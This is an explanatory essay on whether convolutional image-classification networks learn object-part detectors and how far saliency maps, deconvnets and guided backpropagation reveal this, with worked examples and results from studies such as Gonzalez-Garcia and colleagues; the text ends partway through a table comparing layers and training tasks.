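# Do convolutional networks learn object parts, and what do saliency maps show about them?

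## How a convolutional network works, and what a part and a saliency map are

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes an image and gives a score to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "car" or "cat". It works in layers, and each layer compares the previous layer's output with many small patterns. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but training on labelled photographs sets the values inside them. The design became standard after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet recognition contest with a network now called AlexNet. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different kind of network, have since taken over.

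Training sets the numbers in the network, so nobody decides beforehand what any piece of it will respond to. Researchers have asked whether the pieces come to match object parts that people recognise, such as wheels and heads. They have also asked how much people can learn about a network from a saliency map, a picture in which colour marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for one prediction. Both questions depend on mechanical details that are easiest to follow with a single image.

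### One image through the network

Li and colleagues start from an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values at each pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, in this case 5 × 5 × 3. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. The resulting number is large when the patch fits the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter 5 pixels wide has 28 possible positions across a 32-pixel image (32 − 5 + 1) and 28 down it, so the result is a 28 × 28 grid of numbers.

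That grid is called an activation map, and the filter that produced it is called a unit. Papers also call a unit a "filter", "channel" or "neuron". A layer with six units produces six activation maps, one for each pattern.

The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a step like this, two convolutional layers in a row would be equivalent to one larger convolution, so there would be no benefit to stacking them.

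Many networks then shrink the maps by pooling. Max pooling over two-by-two blocks keeps only the largest number in each block, so it reduces a grid with the rows (1, 1, 2, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (3, 2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4) to a grid with the rows (6, 8) and (3, 4). The smaller grid still shows roughly where a strong response occurred, but not its exact position.

Pooling turns the six 28 × 28 maps into six maps of 14 × 14. Each filter in the second convolutional layer spans all six maps, just as each filter in the first layer spanned all three colours, and might have, for example, 5 × 5 × 6 weights. A unit in the second layer therefore responds to arrangements of the first layer's patterns. This is why people expected deeper units to respond to something like a wheel, which is an arrangement of arcs, spokes and dark rubber.

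The receptive field of a value in an activation map is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer it is 5 pixels wide. L layers of filters K pixels wide, with no shrinking between them, give a receptive field 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels wide, so two layers of 5 × 5 filters give 9 pixels. With the pooling step between them the width is 14 pixels, because one step in the pooled map covers two pixels of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated widths of 195 pixels for the final activation maps of AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are later networks that recur in this literature. ResNet-50's receptive field is wider than the images such networks usually take as input.

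The centre of that region has the most influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has substantial influence. Even so, a strong value deep in the network gives only a rough position for whatever caused it.

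After the last convolutional layer, most of the older networks have a few fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the logits are 2 for car, 1 for bus and 0 for cat, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Their sum is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

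Many explanation methods work on the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others. For example, if the logit for bus drops from 1 to 0, the probability of car rises to 0.79, although the evidence for a car has not changed.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient measures how fast an output changes when each input changes slightly. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, uses an example that includes the product of two numbers, q = 3 and z = −4, with the output −12. Raising q to 3.1 moves the output to −12.4, a change of −4 per unit of q. Raising z to −3.9 instead moves the output to −11.7, a change of +3 per unit of z. The gradient is the pair (−4, 3). Each number in the pair equals the current value of the other input, so the gradient is different at other values of q and z.

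A convolutional network is also a function from numbers to numbers, but with far more inputs. Stanford University's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, so we can take its gradient. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and the gradient of the car logit has one number for each, the rate at which the logit changes as that value increases. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all of these numbers in one backward pass by multiplying the local rates of change layer by layer. Each ReLU passes the gradient back only where its input was positive. Training uses the same algorithm to find how the weights should change, but to explain an output we keep the weights fixed and compute how changes to the pixels would affect the logit.

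An attribution method assigns each pixel or region a number for its share in the network's output, and a saliency map displays those numbers over the image. The simplest method uses the plain gradient. Others cover pieces of the image and record how much the score falls. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides the methods into those that manipulate the image and those that compute some version of the gradient, and it lists half a dozen other names for saliency maps.

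### Parts and part detectors

A semantic part is a region of an object that people recognise and name, such as a wheel, a muzzle or a wing. A part detector is a unit, or a combination of units, that responds reliably to a semantic part and to little else. A unit that has high values all over every car is therefore not a wheel detector, even though it has high values on the wheels.

To test a candidate, researchers need photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the parts. They turn each peak in the unit's activation map into a predicted box, with the activation as its score, and compare the predicted boxes with the annotated ones. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotated wheel is 10 × 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 4 pixels too far to the right. The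 boxes share 6 × 10 = 60 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 60 = 140, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. If the predicted box were one more pixel to the right, the IoU would be 50/150, or 0.33. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) counted a detection as correct at an IoU of 0.4 or more, so the first box would pass and the second would fail.

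With that rule settled, two simple scores are available. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotated parts that the detector found. Suppose that a set of photographs contains four wheels and a unit yields five detections, which the researcher ranks from the strongest activation to the weakest:

| Rank | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
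|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall. Its basic form takes the precision at each rank where the detector finds a wheel, counts zero for each wheel it misses, and averages over all the wheels: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. If the two false alarms had the strongest activations and the three correct detections came after them, final precision and recall would be the same, but AP would drop to (0.33 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0) / 4 = 0.36. AP therefore penalises a unit whose strongest responses fall on the wrong things. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision figures before averaging.

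### Responding to a part, using it, and showing it on a map

A high AP for wheels would show that a unit responds to wheels, but not that the network uses that response to recognise cars, because later layers may give the unit almost no weight. Testing this requires an intervention, usually ablation, in which researchers set the unit's output to zero, run the same images again and record how far the class score falls.

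Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet further trained for object detection, both by matching units to object parts and by ablating them. For an average object class, human annotators matched about 18 units to a semantic part, and about 9 units had a marked effect on the class score when ablated. Only about 4 units were in both groups, so about 14 units responded to a part but had little effect on the score when removed one at a time. About 5 of the influential units matched no semantic part, and many of these responded to a fragment of a part or to several parts together.

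These counts are less reliable than they look. The annotators saw only the ten images per class that activated a unit most strongly, and seven that agreed were enough for the unit to count. Removing units one at a time also misses their joint effect. When the researchers zeroed all the units that had no marked effect on their own, the average class score fell by 28.8 from 69.2, compared with a fall of 48.6 when they zeroed the 9 or so influential units.

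The remaining question is whether a saliency map can reveal the response or its use. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) treats mapping sensitivities from input to output and interpreting single units as separate problems, with good reason. A saliency map assigns a number to each pixel. It is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not it looks plausible to people. If a faithful map is bright on the wheels, then the wheel pixels affected the score. The same map could come from a network with one unit for wheels, or from a network with no wheel detector but a dozen units for arcs, rubber texture and spokes.

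A gradient map shows where a network's score is sensitive, while a claim about internal representation is about what the network computed there. Two networks can compute different things and still have the same map. Suppose two toy networks each take two pixels, x and y. The first computes x × y and the second computes (x² + y²) / 2. For an image with x = 2 and y = 2, both give the score 4 and have the gradient (2, 2), so their gradient maps are identical. But only the first score requires both pixels to be bright. With x = 4 and y = 0, the first network gives 0 and the second gives 8.

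In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues show a saliency map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour or their shape mattered. In another example, a network estimated the ages of three people as 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three maps were bright around the eyes. The researchers then split each attribution up by unit and looked at images for which those units mattered most. They described different features for each prediction: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest person. These descriptions are also interpretations, since people supplied them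 by looking at example pictures, but they concern something that the three maps did not contain. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding human concepts inside networks, likewise states that heatmaps explain single decisions but give no insight into a network's internal encodings.

Even the locations that a saliency map marks need checking, because nobody knows independently what a trained network relied on in an ordinary photograph. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 labelled a picture of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient map was bright on the dog and on some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method from 2017, marked only the area of the book. The network may have relied on the book, though readers will probably prefer the gradient map because they know what a greyhound is.

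## 2012–2014: the first pictures of what units respond to

When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, only its first layer was easy to interpret. First-layer filters are small blocks of colour weights, so people can view them as pictures, most of which show edges and colour contrasts. The weights in a fourth-layer filter apply to the third layer's activation maps instead of to colours, so people can't interpret them as a picture. Over the next two years, three groups published ways to turn deeper activations into pictures, and many researchers came to assume that networks learn object parts.

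### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a trained network backwards to find what had caused a given activation. They used a close relative of AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, and attached a "deconvolutional network", or deconvnet, which has the same filters and pooling layers but carries numbers from the units towards the pixels. For each activation, they ran the photograph forward, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and worked back down through the layers, with three steps at each layer.

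The first step reverses max pooling. If a block has the rows (1, 1) and (5, 6), pooling keeps only the 6, and Zeiler and Fergus recorded its position, the bottom right, in what they called a switch. The reverse step sends the block's signal to the bottom right and sets the other three cells to zero. The second step is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers in the signal to zero. The third step runs the filters in reverse. It spreads each number over the patch that the filter covered in the forward pass, in proportion to the filter's weights, and adds up overlapping contributions. The result at the bottom of the network is a picture in pixels.

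The switches come from one photograph, so the picture is specific to that photograph and is not a general template of what the unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus noted that the picture resembles a small piece of the original image, with more weight on whatever contributed to the activation.

Zeiler and Fergus chose a random subset of units and found the nine strongest activations of each among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They projected each activation back to pixel space and printed the projections beside the matching image patches. Layer 2 units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 units to textures, such as mesh patterns and text. Layer 4 units were more class-specific, with one responding to dog faces and another to birds' legs. Layer 5 units responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The projections sometimes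 corrected the impression given by the patches. For example, the patches for one layer 5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background.

The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet. The pictures showed gaps in the patterns its first two layers covered, and artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The share of validation photographs whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. So the pictures did contain information about the network, at least in the lower layers.

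### Sliding a grey square over the photograph

A projection shows what activated a unit, but not whether the class score depended on it. To test this, Zeiler and Fergus covered a small part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network again, and repeated the process with the square in other positions across the image. Each time they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activation of the layer-5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

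They published three examples, and in two of them the strongest unit responded to a different region from the one that most affected the class score. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest unit responded to the dog's face. Covering the face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the score depended on the dog.

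When the square covered the region shown in the unit's projection, the unit's activation dropped, which Zeiler and Fergus took as confirmation that the projections were accurate. The class score dropped when the square covered the object, so they concluded that the network was locating objects and not just using the surrounding scene. Their evidence was three photographs, which is weak support for a claim about a thousand classes. Bau lists other drawbacks of the method: the choice of a grey square is arbitrary, a single map takes hundreds of runs of the network, and each map describes only one image.

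Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether a convolutional network learns that the left eye of one dog corresponds to the left eye of another, even though its design doesn't specify this. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part of the face in each, and noted whether each activation in a layer rose or fell. Then they measured how often these directions of change disagreed between pairs of dogs. A lower score means that masking the part had a more consistent effect.

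| Masked region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

The effect is clear for the eyes in layer 5 and weaker for the nose, where the error ranges overlap with those for random regions. It almost disappears by layer 7, a fully connected layer. Zeiler and Fergus claimed only "some degree of correspondence", which seems about right because they tested only five dogs. The result also concerns the whole layer, so it could hold even if no single unit responded to eyes.

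### The gradient map and the synthetic class image

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the class score instead of a unit. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a given photograph I₀ we can approximate it by one:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

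This is the first-order Taylor expansion. For the earlier toy network with the score x × y, the approximation at x = 2, y = 2 is 4 + 2(x − 2) + 2(y − 2). If both pixels rise to 2.1, the approximation gives 4.4 and the true score is 4.41. If both drop to zero, the approximation gives −4 and the true score is 0. A gradient map is therefore a good guide to how small pixel changes affect the score, but it may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a wheel from the picture.

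To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would raise or lower the score a lot. The map needs only one backward pass, so it takes far less computation than sliding a square across the image.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman expected the brightest pixels in a gradient map to lie on the object, and tested this by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which programs had to draw a box around the object. They used the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's. Because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, a standard segmentation algorithm then used these samples to find the rest of it. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained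 on annotated boxes. The network behind the gradient maps was trained only on class labels, so the maps did carry information about where objects were, though the segmentation algorithm also contributed to the result.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the gradient to produce an image from scratch. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels, step by step, to maximise

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S is the logit of the chosen class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on extreme values. They began with an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had used this kind of optimisation on other networks in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, which depends on the other classes' logits as well, but the images were less distinct. The finished images show several aspects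 of a class's appearance at once.

An image that maximises a unit's response can look nothing like the images that normally trigger it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise, such as television static. The most probable noise image has the average value at every pixel, so the optimisation may produce a plain grey square. Real noise never looks like that, and a reader who saw only the square would misunderstand what the unit responds to.

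### Three rules for one ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet and the gradient map are almost the same calculation. At a convolutional layer, the deconvnet runs the filters in reverse, as backpropagation does. At a max-pooling layer, its switches send the signal to the position of the maximum, which backpropagation also does. The two methods differ only at the ReLU step. Either can start from a unit or from a class logit.

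Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a third version because their network had no pooling layers and hence no switches. A deconvnet without switches needs no photograph, so it might show what a unit had learned in general. This worked for the first three layers, but higher up the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They attributed this to higher units responding to many different arrangements of pixels, which leaves no single image to recover. They therefore used the photograph in another way, through guided backpropagation, which combines the two existing rules.

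Suppose that on the way forward three ReLUs received the inputs (2, −1, 3), and that on the way back the signals (−1, 4, 5) arrive at them:

| Method | A signal passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the forward input was positive | (−1, 0, 5) |
| Deconvolutional network | the signal is positive | (0, 4, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 5) |

At the first ReLU, the signal of −1 means that a higher value there would lower the output we are explaining. The gradient keeps this negative evidence, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that neither method can identify a negative influence on the output. At the second ReLU, the forward input was −1, so the output was zero and would have stayed zero if the input had changed slightly. The true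 gradient there is therefore 0, but the deconvnet passes 4. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that guided backpropagation, their own method, and the deconvnet both compute an "imputed" gradient, not a real one.

Guided backpropagation produced by far the sharpest pictures. To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added pooling to their trained network, which gave the deconvnet its switches, and also tested a network trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation looked cleaner in both. Sharpness turned out to be a poor reason to trust it. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie and Zhang (2018) argued that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input image, regardless of the network's decision. Guided backpropagation also later failed tests in which researchers randomised the network's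 weights.

### From pictures to parts

The argument for part detectors was roughly that a unit whose nine strongest activations all fall on dog faces detects dog faces, and that other units detect birds' legs or text. Deeper layers respond to larger and more specific things, which was taken to mean that the network recognises an object by first recognising its parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this suggestion to Zeiler and Fergus and also to Simonyan and colleagues, but the latter had visualised class scores and made no claim of their own about units inside the network.

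Nine images out of 50,000 are weak evidence that a unit "detects" dog faces, because they don't show the unit's weaker responses or the dog faces it missed. If a collection had 100 dog faces and a unit's nine strongest activations fell on nine of them, while all its other activations fell on something else, the nine pictures would look perfect, but the unit's average precision would be 0.09. Zeiler and Fergus picked their units at random, which protects against choosing only the attractive ones but doesn't show how those units respond to the remaining images.

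In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), researchers ran about 10 million image regions through a version of AlexNet. For individual units in the last convolutional layer, they displayed the 16 regions that activated each unit most strongly. Some units responded to human faces and others to text. One responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, and another to red blobs. The researchers concluded that a small number of the layer's units were tuned to particular classes, while shape, texture, colour and material were represented across many units.

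A 2018 review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, calls the subjective interpretation of pictures of what units respond to a major limitation, because the people interpreting them usually invented the method. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which researchers may find what they already believe. The early interpretations were not necessarily wrong, but they had not yet been tested in a way that could disprove them. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues later used annotated photographs to count part detectors, they found detectors for 34 of 105 parts.

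### The random-direction objection

Within weeks of the first pictures, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* whether single units were the right thing to look at. A layer with n units represents each image as n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A single unit gives the point's position along one axis, but we could equally well study its position along any other direction by taking a weighted sum of the units.

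Suppose a layer has two units and three images give the activations (5, 1), (4, 4) and (0, 6). The first unit responds most to the first image and the second unit to the third. In the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sums are 3.8, 5.6 and 4.8. The largest sum is for the second image, which isn't the top image for either unit.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions, which are sums of the units' activations with random weights. They used a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and then AlexNet, and searched images that the network had not seen in training. For the digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal. The images furthest along a random direction also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left for one direction. For AlexNet, too,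 the photographs for random directions appeared as meaningful as those for single units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

If they were right, a unit that seems to respond to dog faces would not be special, because the network would be no more likely to align "dog face" with a unit than with any other direction. I think the evidence better supports a less drastic reading.

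If the top images look coherent even for a random direction, coherence is not enough to show that a unit is a part detector. The network may simply place similar images close together, so that the images at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other. Szegedy and colleagues also judged coherence by eye and did not score it, so the top images for units could still have been more coherent than those for random directions, by a margin too small to see in a few rows of pictures.

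There is reason to expect units to differ from random directions, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested networks with new activation functions that created a different set of special directions, and after training the activations clustered around those directions rather than around the units. The choice of activation function therefore affects where activations gather, and with an ordinary ReLU the units are more worth examining than random directions. But activations can gather around a unit's axis without the unit matching anything people would call a part. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) keeps the more general view of Szegedy and colleagues and treats a network's features as directions, whether or not they coincide with single units.

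## 2014–2018: counting part detectors against annotations

In early work, researchers judged what units detected from pictures they had made themselves, usually with nine or sixteen examples per unit. From 2014, researchers began counting the units that detected parts. Some paid crowd workers to label what each unit responded to, and others compared activations with photographs whose parts had already been labeled. They found fewer part detectors than the earlier pictures had led people to expect.

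### Paying strangers to label units

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One was trained to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The researchers chose scenes because nobody knows what the useful parts of an object are. People name the eyes, nose and mouth, but a network could divide a face differently and recognise it just as well. The pieces of a bedroom are less open to dispute. The researchers deleted annotated objects from bedroom photographs one at a time, for as long as the scene network still gave the right answer, and the bed remained in 87% of cases.

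For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and showed only the region that the unit responded to. They estimated the size of that region by moving a patch 11 pixels wide across each photograph, in about 5,000 positions, and recording how much the activation changed. In the last pooled layer of the scene network, the region averaged about 72 pixels wide, although the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide.

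Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then named the common theme of the 60 images and marked any that didn't fit. They also put the theme in one of six groups: simple elements and colours, textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images that the unit did not respond to. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above the researchers' 75% cutoff.

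Units for object parts were more common in the ImageNet network than in the scene network, and most common around the fourth convolutional layer. In the last layer of the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 units responded to dogs and several more to dogs' bodies or legs. The scene network had more units for whole objects, although its training photographs had no object labels. Still, 115 of its 256 last-layer units detected no object. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This suggested that a network learns to detect the things that are useful for its task, and later work tested the same idea on parts.

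Sixty images are better evidence than nine, and the paid workers who judged them had no reason to favor a particular result. But the workers saw only the images that produced each unit's strongest responses, so a unit could score 100% as a lamp detector while failing to respond to most of the lamps in the collection.

### Looking for parts in clusters

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, doubted that single units were the right place to look for parts. They treated the activations of all 512 units at one position in the fourth pooled layer of VGG-16 as a vector and scaled it to length 1, which keeps the proportions between units but discards the overall strength. With two units, for example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). They grouped vectors from photographs of one object class with a standard clustering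 algorithm, then merged clusters that were too similar. For cars this left 176 clusters, which they called visual concepts.

A cluster works as a part detector if we count every image patch whose point lies close enough to the cluster's centre as a detection. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven landmarks of cars, such as wheels and headlights, and picked the best unit and the best cluster for each. The average AP was 0.38 for single units, 0.45 for clusters and 0.58 for a classifier trained on labelled landmarks. They then annotated 35 car parts more densely, and the averages were 0.36 for units and 0.53 for clusters. For the nose of an aeroplane, though, the best unit scored 0.41 and the best cluster 0.21.

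With 512 clusters and no merging, the average for the car landmarks was 0.48 with scaling and 0.35 without it, and the lower figure is below that for single units. So the information about parts was mainly in the proportions between the units' responses. A scaled cluster centre is a direction, as in the random-direction objection, but the algorithm chose it because many image patches lie near it. Combinations of units also carry information about other properties of an image. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) separated content from style in combinations of units that overlap heavily.

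Most clusters matched either one named part or two or three that look alike, such as a car's side window and front window. Several clusters could also cover different regions of the same part, and some clusters responded to background such as sky or railway track.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, a detection counted as correct if it fell within 56 pixels of the landmark, which is a quarter of the image's shorter side (224 pixels). Second, the clusters show that researchers can read parts out of the layer's activity, but not that later layers do so, because the network never computes the distance to a cluster centre.

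### Turning a unit into a part detector

The most thorough count came from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects. They drew a box around each outline, merged labels such as "front left wheel" and "back left wheel", and dropped parts that were tiny or rare, leaving 105 parts of 16 object classes. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs with boxes around whole objects, but never on part labels.

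They turned each unit into a detector as follows.

1. Every peak in the unit's activation map becomes a detection, however weak, with the activation as its score. No part is lost because its activation was too low, and weak false alarms cost little, because AP depends mostly on the top of the ranking.
2. A linear formula converts the peak's receptive field into a box. Its inputs are the position of the peak and the nine activations in the 3 × 3 block around it, and its outputs are the position, width and height of the box. The researchers fitted a separate formula to the annotations for every pair of unit and part.
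3. A detection is correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.4 with an annotated part. This is lenient, since a box of the right size can miss by four-tenths of the part's width and still pass.
4. A search then looks for sets of units that detect the part better together than any of them does alone.

The second step is necessary because the receptive field of a fifth-layer unit covers most of the object. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to an ear that measures 40 by 40 pixels, but its receptive field measures 160 by 160. Even if the ear lies inside the receptive field, the IoU is only 1,600/25,600, or 0.06. Without the formula, the unit would fail on every ear.

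The researchers searched with a genetic algorithm because 256 units have too many combinations to try them all. The algorithm started with 200 random combinations of about five units each and scored each by its AP. It then mixed the better ones together, switched some units in or out at random, and repeated this for 100 generations. In ten runs for car wheels, the algorithm chose different numbers of units, about 16 on average, but the AP was almost identical each time.

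The photographs also made the task easier. The network saw only crops around objects of the right class, so a unit for cow heads could not raise a false alarm on a fence or a person. The crops came from photographs that the network had trained on, and the search chose combinations by the same AP that the study reported. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made the test easy on purpose, so that nobody could blame a harsh test if few parts emerged. But this also makes the parts that did emerge harder to interpret.

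### Thirty-four parts, or seventy-one

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than 0 to 1. With the raw receptive fields as boxes, the best fifth-layer unit for each part had a mean AP of 6.1. The box formula raised this to 19.0, and the best combinations of units, found by a genetic search, reached 24.2. Using all 256 units at once gave only 9.2, because irrelevant units added false alarms. Combining the units with the best individual scores gave 18.8, because those units tended to find the same examples of a part, while the genetic search chose units that found different ones.

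The averages hide large differences between parts:

| Part | Best single unit | Best combination | Units in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Cat head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Person head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Aeroplane body | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Cow head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Cat eye | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Person foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

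In the study, the unit for people's heads came about as close as any to being a single-unit part detector. Detecting cow heads took a combination of 34 units, and hardly any units in the layer responded reliably to feet or eyes. A few units detected parts across object classes, including some that detected wheels on both cars and bicycles.

The researchers counted a part as emerging if the best combination of units scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts did. This cutoff doesn't mark a natural break in the scores. Human hair passed with 30.6 and horse legs with 33.0, while cow muzzles failed with 26.2. The count also includes parts that pass only when units are combined, such as aeroplane bodies and cow heads.

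The results are better if false alarms are ignored. By that criterion, some combination found more than half of the annotated examples for 71 of the 105 parts, and as many as 80% for car doors, bicycle wheels and dog heads. For many parts, then, the layer has units that usually respond when the part is present but also respond to many other things. Such units could still be useful to the network, since later layers combine many of them, but they are not part detectors in the usual sense.

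AP tended to be higher for parts that were larger relative to their object, with a correlation of 0.7 across the 105 parts (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line). Some of this must come from the scoring rule, because the same error lowers the IoU more for a small part. A four-pixel error cuts the IoU to 0.43 for a 10-pixel wheel but only to 0.82 for a 40-pixel torso.

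First-layer filters are only 11 pixels wide and respond to edges and colours, so they can't detect torsos. Yet the layer's best single unit scored 73.0 for the body of a bottle, 48.7 for horse torsos and 43.1 for cow torsos, all above the threshold of 30. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the formula enlarges the boxes, and that without it these units score zero. The scores are probably high because the crops fit tightly around the object and the formula receives the position of the peak, so it can place a box where torsos usually are. A score above 30 for a torso or a bottle is therefore weak evidence of what the unit responds to. Scores for small parts are more reliable, because a guess about the usual position is seldom accurate enough. For people's heads, the best first-layer unit scored 6.6 and the best fifth-layer unit 58.2.

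### Layers, architectures and training tasks

In the main network, the average AP of the best combinations rose with every layer, from 9.6 to 14.4, 19.1, 21.1 and 24.2. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on five other networks. For VGG-16, the layer numbers in the table refer to the last layer of each block, so "layer 3" means the last layer of the third block.

| Network | Training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
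|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Scenes only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Object detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

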